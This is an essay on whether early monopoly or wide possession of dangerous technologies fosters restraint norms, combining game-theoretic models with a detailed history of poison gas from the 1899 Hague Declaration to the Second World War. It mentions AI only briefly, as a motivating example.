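# Concentrated or Diffuse: Does Early Possession of a Dangerous Technology Favour Restraint?

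## Possession, restraint norms and the rival predictions

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that actors should not use, hold or pass on a technology, or should do so only within limits. Such norms have formed around some dangerous technologies but not others, and scholars disagree about why. Part of the disagreement concerns who gets the technology first. A country that has it alone for some years may be able to set the rules before anyone else has a say. If several countries get it at about the same time, each has reason to fear the others, and that fear may restrain them all. Poison gas, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, armed drones and cyber operations have all raised this question since 1899. It has returned with advanced AI, where some people want a few developers or governments to hold the strongest systems and others want them spread widely.

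### Who holds the technology

An actor has a monopoly when it alone can use the technology. The United States had one on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Two to about ten actors form a small group of holders when only they can use the technology. Possession is diffuse when many actors can use the technology or could soon. The definition includes actors that could soon use it because a weapon may be within easy reach of fifty governments when only six have built it. Software can pass from monopoly to diffuse possession within hours, as happens when a developer releases an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

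These counts are worldwide, but most wars have two sides. If eight states have a weapon and one of them attacks a ninth that does not, the attacker is as safe from retaliation with that weapon as a monopolist would be. This is one-sided possession, in which one party to a conflict has the weapon and the other cannot reply with it, regardless of how many holders there are worldwide. Anyone who looks only at the world total will mistake such a case for mutual deterrence.

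The first country to hold a weapon need not be the first to use it. The United States was both with the atomic bomb, but the order is less clear with gas. According to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the French were experimenting with tear gas grenades early in the First World War, before Germany made the first large-scale chlorine attack at Ypres. A first holder that abstains sets an example of restraint for later holders, while the first user sets the opposite example, even if other countries had the weapon before it.

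### What counts as restraint, and as lasting restraint

Scholars of international relations generally define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*). "Appropriate" implies a moral judgement, which makes norms hard to observe, since a state that forgoes a weapon may simply have no use for it. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look at how governments justify themselves. For example, the United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in South Korea, which it would not have had to do without a norm against them.

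Restraint norms can forbid using a weapon (non-use), having it (non-possession) or giving it to others (non-transfer). Governments often accept one of these norms and reject another. The nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and most of them try to stop the weapons from spreading, yet together they keep thousands.

Scholars call a non-use norm a taboo when it is so strong that leaders hardly consider use and regard any use, however small, as crossing a line. The usual example is the nuclear taboo. Under reciprocity, each side holds back because it expects the other to answer a violation in kind. Between two armed rivals, a taboo and reciprocity look the same because neither side uses the weapon. They can be distinguished when only one side has the weapon, because the victim cannot retaliate in kind and only a taboo, or some other drawback to using the weapon, can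 restrain the attacker.

A norm counts as durable here if it still shapes conduct after new actors acquire the technology, after a war in which breaking the norm would have been advantageous, and after somebody breaks it. Restraint on bombing cities failed the last of these tests in 1940, following a single accident. Germany and Britain at first confined themselves to military targets. Then, as Lamberth and Scharre recount, German bombers flew off course in August and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Many norms have never faced a test of this kind, and we cannot tell from years of compliance how they would hold up in one.

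### Four predictions

The argument that monopoly favours restraint starts from the sole holder's influence. What it does with the weapon sets the first precedent. It also bargains from strength, because it can offer to share the technology or give it up, subject to inspections, when nobody else has anything comparable to trade. Mazanec (2015), in *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable*, counts "unitary dominance" by one actor among the secondary conditions that affect whether a norm emerges, and gives the early American nuclear monopoly as the example. Another is slow spread of the weapon, which leaves time for a norm to form. However, nobody can punish a monopolist, and a monopolist able to shape a norm may not want one. Mazanec also expects the states with the most powerful cyber weapons to be the likeliest to resist limits on them.

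People who trust reciprocity expect more restraint when there are several holders, because the holders can retaliate against one another. A government at war will take that threat seriously even when it has stopped caring about its reputation. James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Lamberth and Scharre report his main findings that reciprocity was the key to compliance, that a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". Even so, reciprocity has not protected everyone. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds that states have generally followed the chemical weapons treaties, while limits on targeting civilians have generally failed.

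Reciprocity also requires the holders to agree on what they are forgoing and to watch one another closely enough to catch a cheat. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted by Lamberth and Scharre, argue that the openness that reassures a rival about compliance may also show the rival where to strike. All of this gets harder with more parties. Two superpowers could settle much of Cold War arms control between themselves and then bring others along. By contrast, Mazanec points out that the world had eight great powers in 1910, and that their number complicated agreement on aerial bombing.

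Both arguments assume that the holders make the norm. The political scientist Petrova looked instead at the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States, Russia and China all opposed. She found that the norms gained support because of that opposition, with campaigning organisations and a group of leading states driving them. On this view, the number of holders matters less than whether outsiders organise. The land-mine case supports this view less clearly than it first appears to, because many of the states involved had mines of their own. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the decision of two producers, France and Britain, to back the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped persuade the others. Outsiders can make a weapon disreputable, but they cannot by themselves stop anyone from using it. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm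 cannot achieve its purpose without it, and a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical in that sense.

The last prediction is that possession hardly matters, because states give up weapons they can do without. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, put military value first among the considerations that make states want limits. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose work they review, likewise call a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important factor. Their best evidence is the comparison of nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet chemical weapons are the ones nearly every state has renounced, because they are less useful to their owners. Mazanec (2014), in *Norm Wars*, draws a related conclusion from case studies of gas and germ weapons, strategic bombing and nuclear arms, arguing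 that a norm emerges when powerful states think it serves their interests. This argument is hard to test because people tend to judge how useful a weapon was partly by whether anyone used it. A fair test needs a judgement of military value made before the outcome was known.

### Restraint as a repeated game

A small model shows what each prediction depends on. In each of a series of rounds, two holders of a weapon each decide whether to use it. If only one uses it, that holder gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both use it, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each holder does better by using the weapon whatever the other does, so both use it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

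Repetition can rescue them. Let d be the weight a holder puts on the next round compared with this one, somewhere between 0 (only today counts) and 1 (the future counts fully). Suppose each side will hold back until the other uses the weapon, and will then use it in every round for good. Holding back forever is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

Breaking the restraint is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or

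5 + d/(1 − d).

Restraint does at least as well as cheating when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Garrido-Merchán (2026) gets the same threshold from the same payoffs in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating once divided by the difference in payoff between using the weapon alone and mutual use. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies this formula to an experiment with human and AI players, where the payoffs were 37 for cheating alone, 30 for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual cheating, so cooperation needed a weight of only 7/20, or 0.35.

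Real reprisals are usually shorter than permanent punishment. Under tit-for-tat, each side copies the other's last move, so a single violation brings a single round of punishment. With the same payoffs, the threshold weight on the future rises to two-thirds, because a cheat can now do well by alternating between attack and restraint. Garrido-Merchán calculates that at a weight of 0.6, steady restraint is worth 7.5 and alternation 7.81. Milder punishment therefore sustains restraint only among more patient holders.

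Even with patient holders, restraint is only one possible outcome. Mutual use in every round is also an equilibrium, since neither side gains by stopping alone, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two occurs. Mistakes can also undermine restraint, because a holder that has only unclear evidence of what its rival did will sometimes punish an innocent party, as happened over London and Berlin in 1940. If it waits for certainty, its threat deters less.

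The figures 5, 3 and 1 are invented, and the argument from usefulness is in effect that these payoffs matter more than the number of players. If the payoff for using the weapon alone rises from 5 to 11, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If that payoff falls below 3, neither side gains by breaking a restraint that the other keeps, however impatient it is. If a holder prefers mutual use to mutual restraint, no bargain is possible. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls that situation Deadlock and passes on a colleague's advice to suspect Deadlock first when states fight, and Harmony, where no one was ever tempted to cheat, first when they cooperate. By that advice, a long record of non-use is weak evidence for a norm until someone has shown that the weapon would have been worth using.

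With only one holder, there is no retaliation. The monopolist gets 5 in each round it uses the weapon and, if peace is worth the same to it as before, 3 in each round it abstains. It will abstain only if using the weapon reduces its payoff by at least 2 a round through something other than retaliation, such as lost allies, a damaged reputation, or the consciences of its leaders and voters. Patience makes no difference, because the gain and the loss both recur in every round. An attacker whose victim lacks the weapon is in the same position for as long as the conflict lasts, unless another holder is prepared to punish it on the victim's behalf.

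Monopolies end, and a monopolist that foresees this has another reason for restraint. Suppose a rival gets the weapon after k rounds, then meets past restraint with restraint and past use with permanent use. The same algebra as before shows that abstaining is worthwhile when d^k is at least 0.5. The weight d must therefore be at least 0.5 for a monopoly of one round, 0.84 for four rounds and 0.93 for ten. A long monopoly gives a norm more time to form, as Mazanec says, but it also delays the rival's response, so only a very patient government will be moved by that prospect. The calculation also favours restraint by assuming that the later rival will hold the monopolist's earlier conduct against it.

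### The numbers problem

With more than two holders, the chance that at least one gives in matters more than the temptation each one faces. Suppose each holder complies over some period with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The probability that all comply is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of holders, which is 0.90 for 2 holders, 0.60 for 10, and 0.08 for 50. For 50 holders to have the same 0.90 chance of full compliance as 2, each would have to comply with probability 0.998.

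Oye names the number of players as one of three conditions that affect cooperation among states, along with the payoffs and the prospect of meeting again. In theory, patient enough players can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. In practice, a holder must be able to tell who cheated and retaliate in kind against that state alone. This is simple between two rivals, since only the other side could have cheated and only it would suffer the retaliation. Among fifty holders, the cheater may be hard to identify, and a general return to the weapon would also punish the forty-nine that complied. States can partly avoid these problems by splitting a large agreement into bilateral or regional deals, but Oye notes that they lose some of the gains from cooperation.

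There is a good objection to this arithmetic, which is that it treats one violation as the end of the norm. Scharre and Lamberth observe that few arms control agreements have no violations at all, and that some of the most successful, including the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, have had violators. Laws against theft do not lapse when someone steals. If a norm can survive violations by up to a tenth of the holders, the figures change completely:

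| Number of holders | Chance that all comply | Chance that no more than a tenth violate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

Large numbers are no longer a disadvantage, and fifty holders even do slightly better than two, because the share of violators in a big group stays close to the average of 5 per cent. How reassuring this is depends on the weapon. A norm against gas can survive a gas attack, but if a single use of a weapon could kill millions, the norm's survival afterwards would be little comfort, and the middle column is the relevant one.

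The assumption that holders act independently is also weak. Morrow found that one side's violations nearly always drew violations from the other, which implies that breaches cluster. The right-hand column is therefore too optimistic for holders who are fighting each other. Compliance can cluster too. If all fifty governments have come to regard a weapon as unacceptable, the chance that they all comply is much higher than 0.08.

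### How norms take hold

Finnemore and Sikkink describe how governments might come to see a weapon that way. In the first of their three stages, a norm emerges when people they call norm entrepreneurs persuade some governments to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Genevese banker, persuaded governments to protect the wounded in war after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, and he helped found the organisation that became the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they usually need treaties or other written rules that define violations.

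If enough states adopt the norm, it passes a tipping point and a "cascade" follows. Governments join quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to be legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. In the last stage the norm becomes habit. Officials learn it in training and nobody debates it any longer, which makes it both very strong and hard to see.

Finnemore and Sikkink read the evidence as showing that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, then spread to about forty-eight more in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines had the support of 60 states by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 that had joined the treaty by December, without the United States. The one-third figure is a rule of thumb drawn from cases that did tip. They acknowledge that nobody has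 explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will, and that many never do.

Still, the figure matters to the debate about possession because a third of the world's states is more than sixty governments, so a small group of nuclear or cyber powers cannot produce a cascade by agreeing among themselves. They need support from states without the weapon, and the norm will change what happens in a war only if at least some of the states that have the weapon also accept it.

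The stages may also explain the monopolist's missing 2 points. States that break a norm face disapproval abroad and discomfort at home, and both grow as the norm spreads. A monopoly comes at the start of a weapon's history, when few people have formed a view of it and these pressures are weakest. Young norms are also fragile. In the wars Mazanec examined, when one state violated a norm that others had not yet absorbed, the others quickly dropped it and used the weapon themselves, as happened with gas and bombing in the First World War and with bombing again in the Second.

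## Poison gas, 1899 to 1925

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed not to fire poison gas at one another. No army had gas shells at the time, and the first large gas attack was almost sixteen years away. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* explains that Russia, still largely agrarian, called the conference because it feared the effect of industry on armaments. The delegates failed to limit armaments in general, but they codified the laws of land warfare and added the ban on gas in a short declaration.

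The parties to *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gave up projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) that delegates accepted this largely because they did not think it would matter much. No general had to give up a weapon he already relied on. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, was less willing, arguing that future weapons might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. The United States did not join, and Britain joined only on 30 August 1907, according to the British foreign ministry's treaty papers (FCDO, 1907).

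The Declaration banned only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas. Gas released from cylinders therefore fell outside it, and German commentators could argue that a shell which scattered splinters as well as gas was legal. The Declaration also bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped binding them once a state outside the agreement joined either side. On a literal reading, it had lapsed by April 1917 at the latest, when the United States entered the First World War, three months before the first mustard gas shells were fired.

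Another rule might have closed these gaps. The conference's regulations on land warfare banned "poison or poisoned arms" outright, and a second Hague conference repeated the ban in 1907. In *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, the legal historian Miloš Vec (2017) reviewed the commentaries European lawyers published before the war. Those who explained the rule at all mostly had wells, food and rivers in mind. The French professor Frantz Despagnet was an exception, comparing poisoned air to poisoned water in 1905.

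### Ypres and the Allied reply

Germany, France and Britain all researched chemical weapons before 1914, according to the historian Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*. The French were using tear gas grenades by August 1914. Germany fired irritant shells at the British at Neuve-Chapelle in October and at the Russians at Bolimów the following January. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes all of these as ineffective.

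Late in the afternoon of 22 April 1915, German troops north of Ypres, in Belgium, opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* puts the amount released at 150 to 168 tonnes. The soldiers facing it had no masks, and many panicked. The Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners and about fifty guns, but they had no reserves ready to advance further. General Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the German army, had seen the attack mainly as a diversion while he moved troops to the east.

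Germany had the strongest chemical industry in the world, but its lead in chlorine lasted only five months. British troops had some protection within three weeks of the first German attack, and in June the army issued 2.5 million chemically treated hoods. On 25 September, at Loos, Britain released its own chlorine from about 5,500 cylinders. There was hardly any wind, and in places the gas lingered around the British trenches. In three days it injured 2,639 British soldiers and killed seven.

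Germany's lead in mustard gas, which burns and blisters the skin as well as harming the lungs, lasted much longer. Germany first used it on 12 July 1917 and fired 2,500 tons in ten days. British forces suffered 14,276 gas casualties in the first three weeks, more than in all earlier gas attacks on them combined, and Britain had no mustard gas shells of its own until September 1918. On the Eastern Front, Russia took more than a year to reply to the first German cylinder attack, in May 1915, and Germany made at least ten such attacks there over eighteen months. For much of that time only Germany had the weapon, and nothing suggests that this made it hold back.

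Some Germans had expected the Allies to retaliate. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army on the Western Front, worried that retaliation would favour the Allies because the wind there usually blows from the west. He was right. Britain made 150 of the war's 220 gas-cloud attacks, Germany 50 and France 20. Two days after Ypres, the German officer Rudolf Binding predicted in his diary that the world would rage and then copy the Germans. Mattox, in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, pairs this prediction with the view of a British corps commander, Sir Charles Ferguson, who called gas "a cowardly form of warfare" but concluded that Britain had to use it.

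So retaliation took away the German advantage without stopping the gas, and the armies settled into the mutual-use outcome of the repeated game. By the armistice, gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition, 35 per cent of French, 25 per cent of British and 20 per cent of American, and every major army planned to fire more in 1919. When the Red Cross appealed for an end to gas in February 1918, both sides questioned its motives.

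Estimates of gas casualties and deaths vary widely. Mattox gives about 1.29 million casualties, of whom 93 per cent survived, which implies some 90,000 deaths. Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas* (2014) counts half a million casualties on the Western Front, 25,000 of them fatal, and gives no figure for Russia. That omission probably explains much of the gap, since Russian troops got effective masks late and historians disagree about their losses. Britain officially listed 180,983 soldiers as gassed and 6,062 of those as killed, or 3.3 per cent. After the war, defenders of gas used this low death rate to argue that the weapon was humane. However, according to The Trench, documents declassified later showed that the official statistics had missed whole categories of victims.

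Germany's defenders argued that the gas attack at Ypres did not break the 1899 Declaration because cylinders were not projectiles. They also called the attack a reprisal for French gas. Modern scholars reject that argument, but it makes sense only if the rule was still in force. Fritz Haber, the chemist who planned German gas warfare, said in 1923 that Falkenhayn had reviewed the law himself and was sure he had not broken it. Since Germany's defenders felt they had to justify the attack, a norm existed by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, but it was weak. Vec found that even in Allied countries lawyers said remarkably little about Ypres, and in 1918 a French professor, Antoine Pillet, argued that the Hague ban on poison did not cover gas.

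### From Versailles to Geneva

Article 171 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles treated the use of gas as already illegal and prohibited Germany from making or importing it, but the victors kept their own gas. Winston Churchill, then Britain's war minister, wrote that year that the British had argued at the peace conference for "the retention of gas as a permanent method of warfare". He also favoured using it, mostly in less deadly forms, against what he called "uncivilised tribes". Italy later used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

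The first attempt at a ban that would also bind the victors came at the Washington Naval Conference, which opened in November 1921. A subcommittee of experts reported on 6 January 1922 that nobody could prevent research on new gases or restrict the manufacture of chemicals that industry used in growing quantities. It advised that the only practicable limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians, as with high explosive, which would leave armies free to use gas against one another. By one contemporary account, the American experts firmly favoured unrestricted use.

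The American delegation overrode the experts. It could cite public opinion and the General Board of the US Navy, which warned that gas might "endanger the very existence of civilization". On the day of the report, the delegate Elihu Root proposed a complete ban on using gas in war, in language from the Versailles treaty. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed the ban through, although Price and Tannenwald note that he would have settled for the experts' weaker limits if he had met stiff opposition. He didn't, partly because the delegates again thought the clause unimportant. The clause did nothing to prevent preparations for gas warfare, and the Canadian delegate, Sir Robert Borden, said it only reaffirmed existing law.

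The clause became Article V of a treaty that also restricted submarine warfare. France objected to the submarine rules and refused to ratify, so the treaty never came into force. But five Central American countries put the substance of the gas clause into their own convention in 1923, and its language reappeared in Geneva two years later.

The conference that met in Geneva in May 1925 was about the arms trade, and its first proposals dealt only with conventional weapons. The United States then proposed a ban on trading in poison gas. According to The Trench, the delegates accepted the idea but could not write the rule, because they had no way to separate chemicals meant for war from the same chemicals meant for industry. With little time left, they agreed to ban the use of gas instead of the trade in it. The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 adopted the Washington treaty's prohibition and extended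 it to bacteriological warfare.

Many governments, including those of Britain and France, ratified the Protocol with reservations that left them free to use gas against an enemy that used it first. They could also keep stockpiles and look for deadlier agents, and most of the great powers did. Possession was not banned until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The United States, which had started the discussion, did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. David Reed had argued in the Senate that gas, which might blind an enemy for an hour, was kinder than shrapnel and bayonets.

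### Did the failed ban make the later one possible?

Germany got around the 1899 Hague Declaration's ban at Ypres, and every major army ignored it afterwards. Price (1995), in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, still treats the ban as central to the history of the norm. He asks why chemical weapons carry a stigma that other destructive inventions escaped, and he gives chance a large role in his answer. Price and Tannenwald argue that delegates accepted the 1899 ban because it seemed trivial. Versailles then cited the earlier prohibition, Washington cited Versailles and the treaties before it, and Geneva copied Washington. At each step governments could believe they were repeating an old rule, which is much easier than agreeing on a new one. Price and Tannenwald think the later bans would probably not have passed without the Hague Declaration.

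After the First World War, chemical manufacturers wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being closed. Both ran campaigns, especially in Britain and the United States, that wildly exaggerated what the next gas war would be like. Opponents of gas were spreading the same fears. The manufacturers and gas departments had hoped for money and preparedness, but they unintentionally alarmed the public enough to revive the demand for a ban.

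A simpler explanation is that people banned gas because they had seen what it did. History News Network's *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?* traces today's opposition to the experience of the First World War, and much testimony supports this. Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant major who survived a gas attack near Ypres, wrote that his men "died like rats in a trap" and that his regiment would now take no prisoners. Gas is unlikely to have been on the agenda in 1921 without memories like his.

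But wartime experience did not always lead people to support a ban. The Trench argues that by 1918 front-line soldiers regarded gas as one nuisance among many, like rain, rats and shelling, and other weapons killed far more of them. Several officers who had directed gas warfare came home convinced of its value. Submarines and aircraft had killed civilians too, yet of the three, only gas was completely banned from use in war. The Washington conference let navies keep submarines, under rules to protect merchant ships, and left aircraft to a later meeting.

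Aircraft are an awkward case for Price as well. The 1899 conference had also placed a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons, which several great powers declined to renew in 1907. Nobody at Washington used this weaker precedent as the basis for a prohibition. An old ban evidently needs other support, such as public alarm or a government willing to push for a new one.

Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, points to a much older taboo that treated poisoning as the conduct of criminals, not soldiers. This taboo may explain why gas seemed treacherous to people who accepted high explosive. On its own, it explains less about the 1925 ban, because the lawyers Vec studied had rarely connected the ancient rule with gas. Before anyone knew that the ban would return, the armies valued gas enough to plan on firing more of it in 1919, so they were not just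 discarding a weapon they had found useless.

The war and the scare that followed seem to have put gas on the agenda, while the 1899 Declaration made a complete ban look like a modest request. Price's counterfactual cannot be proved, and Hughes's readiness to accept less than that suggests the result could easily have been different.

### The value of banning a weapon early

In 1899 no country had a gas corps or a stockpile to defend. By 1922 several had both, and their experts advised against a complete ban. This is the best argument for restricting a weapon before anyone has it. But the drafters must then guess what form the weapon will take. At The Hague they expected gas to be delivered in shells, and the first major attack released it from cylinders. Broader wording would have covered cylinders, but it might also have made the delegates take the matter seriously enough to refuse.

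Better wording in the 1899 ban would probably not have saved anyone at Ypres. Falkenhayn wanted a way through the trenches, and the Allies copied him within months even though they had signed the ban too. If Price is right, the ban helped only after the war, when it made it easier for governments to try again to outlaw gas. They had that second chance because gas injured far more people than it killed and decided no campaign. If a weapon could destroy a country in its first use, a ban that began to work only after the first war would come too late.

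## Poison gas, 1925 to 1945

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928, apparently without reserving any right to retaliate. Ethiopia joined on 20 September 1935, and Italian troops invaded it thirteen days later. Italy seems to have held back its gas until December, when an Ethiopian counter-offensive cut some of its supply lines. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) describes how Italian aircraft then dropped mustard gas, at first in bombs and later as a spray, on soldiers who were mostly barefoot or in sandals. Ethiopia had no gas and Italy controlled the air, so this was a clear case of one-sided possession.

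An American intelligence bulletin of 1941 put the total at 4,336 mustard bombs and 540 bombs of an irritant. Nobody knows how many people they killed. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, while Emperor Haile Selassie told the League of Nations in June 1936 that mustard gas had killed tens of thousands.

The Italian dictator Benito Mussolini authorised gas on 27 October 1935 as a last resort against enemy resistance, and by 9 January 1936 he was allowing it simply "in case of necessity". *Force versus law* (1998), a study of the Red Cross during the war, shows that he did not cite the enemy's conduct as a reason until 28 December, after the attacks had begun. Yet Italy argued that the Protocol permitted gas in reply to war crimes, and accused the Ethiopians of atrocities and of firing dumdum bullets. Italian troops forced some captured medical staff to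 sign statements that there had been no gas, and Italy did not officially admit using it until 1996. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, these excuses and denials show that a norm existed. It failed to restrain Italy because Italy faced almost no penalty for breaking it.

Other countries could have penalised Italy for its gas attacks, but Carnevale (2023), in *Proteste inascoltate*, finds that the great powers opposed even an impartial inquiry into them. Britain and France saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. Haile Selassie complained that the League still let Italian troops and supplies through the Suez Canal. The International Committee of the Red Cross had reports from its own staff in Ethiopia but said nothing in public. Its president explained in July 1936 that it had not known the truth.

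### Japan in China

Japan had not ratified the Protocol. Its army began making gas secretly in 1929 on an island in Hiroshima prefecture, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. The fullest account of how it used the gas is *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that draws on American wartime intelligence and the Japanese army's own training papers. In October 1937 the army reportedly set up a field laboratory in Shanghai to find out how well prepared the Chinese were for gas. They were barely prepared, and by the spring of 1938 reports of gas attacks were becoming frequent.

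Most of the gas was irritant smoke, which could kill men without masks. In one battle Japanese troops lit 6,000 to 7,000 smoke candles along five kilometres of front and advanced about three kilometres behind the cloud. They used deadlier agents at Ichang in October 1941, when a Chinese offensive had taken the city and was threatening the ridge beyond it. Japanese guns and aircraft hit the attackers and the low ground behind them with a mixture of mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent, forcing the Chinese to give up the attack. In May 1942, by one account, 300 Japanese soldiers surrounded the village of Peihuan and pumped gas into the tunnels where people were hiding, killing about 800.

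In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened Japan with "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it went on using gas against China. A victim without the weapon needs this kind of outside punishment, but the United States never carried out the threat. The British chiefs of staff had strong evidence of Japanese gas attacks that year but preferred to ignore it, because retaliation might have led to gas attacks on India. The Tokyo war crimes trials touched on Japan's use of gas, but the court held nobody responsible for it.

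Japan was much more careful with opponents who had gas. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) records that Emperor Hirohito approved gas for the army in southern China in July 1940. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army's chief of staff expressly forbade its use, presumably for fear of Western retaliation. Japan gave up little by this, because the French authorities let the troops in without a fight. Stronger evidence comes from 1944, when the army staff asked to use gas against the Americans in the Mariana Islands, in a battle that Japan's commanders expected to be decisive, and General Tojo, the prime minister, refused. That summer Japan also withdrew its chemical weapons from forward areas so that no local commander could provoke American retaliation.

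### Why gas stayed in store in Europe

According to estimates collected by SIPRI, by the end of the Second World War the United States had accumulated about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany 70,000, Britain 35,000 and Japan 7,500. There are no reliable figures for the Soviet Union. The armies had far more gas than they had used in the First World War, but they hardly used any of it on one another.

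There were exceptions, mostly against people who could not retaliate. According to a Soviet account, German troops pumped gas into quarries in the Crimea in May 1942, where soldiers and civilians had taken shelter. The account puts the number of bodies at more than 3,000. General Herman Ochsner, who commanded the German chemical troops, wrote after the war that orders had forbidden such attacks. Germany also murdered prisoners on an enormous scale in its concentration camps with carbon monoxide and Zyklon B, a hydrogen cyanide insecticide, so revulsion at killing people with gas cannot be why it held back on the battlefield.

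Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation, and the participants gave it too. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that "all sensible Army people" thought gas warfare insane when the Allies controlled the air and German cities had so little protection. In 1945, 25 million Germans still had no adequate protection against gas. Germany kept its chemical weapons inside its own borders throughout the war because it did not trust desperate commanders in the field with them, even though this would have delayed any German reprisal. In the first months of the German invasion, the Soviet Union reportedly denied its chemical units even smoke, in case Germany mistook it for gas. These precautions suggest that both governments took the threat of gas warfare seriously.

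However, fear of retaliation cannot easily explain the first half of the war, because Germany had the largest stockpile in 1939 and was better placed than its enemies to drop gas on cities until about mid-1943. The state of the armies explains more. No major power was ready to start a gas war in 1939, though each suspected the others were. The German army did not have enough protective equipment for its own men, and contaminated ground and extra supplies would have slowed the fast armoured advances it relied on. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that Germany's newest agents were not yet in usable weapons when the war began, and that early victories and a shortage of raw materials then lowered the priority of gas.

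By June 1944 Germany had a reason to use gas and a large stock of it. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops landing in Normandy, later wrote that a small amount of long-lasting gas would have been enough to drive his men off Omaha Beach. The head of the American chemical service thought heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months. In 1943 a British planning committee had considered whether the Allies should start using gas. It decided against this mainly because gas would add little to the bombing of Germany but could be decisive against the Allies on the beaches. Gas would therefore have been worth using in Normandy, so the case passes the test that Oye's advice suggests. Fear of retaliation best explains why Germany still did not use it.

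The Geneva Protocol had less direct influence. Britain was bound by it, yet Churchill considered using gas against a German landing in 1940, and in 1944 officials proposed gassing the launching sites of the flying bombs that were hitting London. The historian Richard Overy, reviewing *Holding Their Breath*, a book on Allied policy, in EuropeNow, thinks Britain and the United States hesitated partly because of world opinion, but might have used gas if they had thought it necessary.

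The norm against gas may have had more effect before the war than during it. Public controversy in the 1920s and 1930s had made the use of gas a decision for heads of government, some of whom detested it, including Roosevelt and apparently Hitler, whom British mustard gas had injured in October 1918. Many officers considered gas dishonourable and preferred not to think about it, which is one reason the armies were so badly prepared for gas warfare in 1939. Frederic Brown, whose study of American policy SIPRI cites, concluded that the failure of armed forces to adopt gas as a normal weapon restrained them more than fear of retaliation did. If Brown was right, the norm and the armies' lack of preparation are not separate explanations for restraint.

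### The United States and the Japanese islands

Japan's garrisons in the Pacific fought from caves and tunnels, where gas would have been particularly effective. The Protocol bound neither side. The United States had about eighteen times as much gas as Japan, and no Japanese aircraft could have delivered a serious gas attack on American cities. The United States still did not use gas, although its troops killed Japanese soldiers in caves with flame-throwers and its bombers killed some 80,000 people in Tokyo in one night.

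This looks like good evidence for a taboo, but a taboo in the strict sense would have kept leaders from considering using gas first at all, and American military leaders did consider it. According to one story, which may not be true, the American chiefs of staff approved a plan to gas Iwo Jima before the landing there, and Roosevelt rejected it. There is better evidence that his opposition mattered. Planners assumed that he would refuse any proposal to use gas first, and his chief military aide, Admiral William Leahy, thought that gas would violate "every Christian ethic". After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the planners felt free to raise the subject. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, favoured using gas against the cave defences on Okinawa, and General Joseph Stilwell recommended considering it for the invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands. The chemical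 service estimated that bombing Japan with gas could cause five or ten million casualties.

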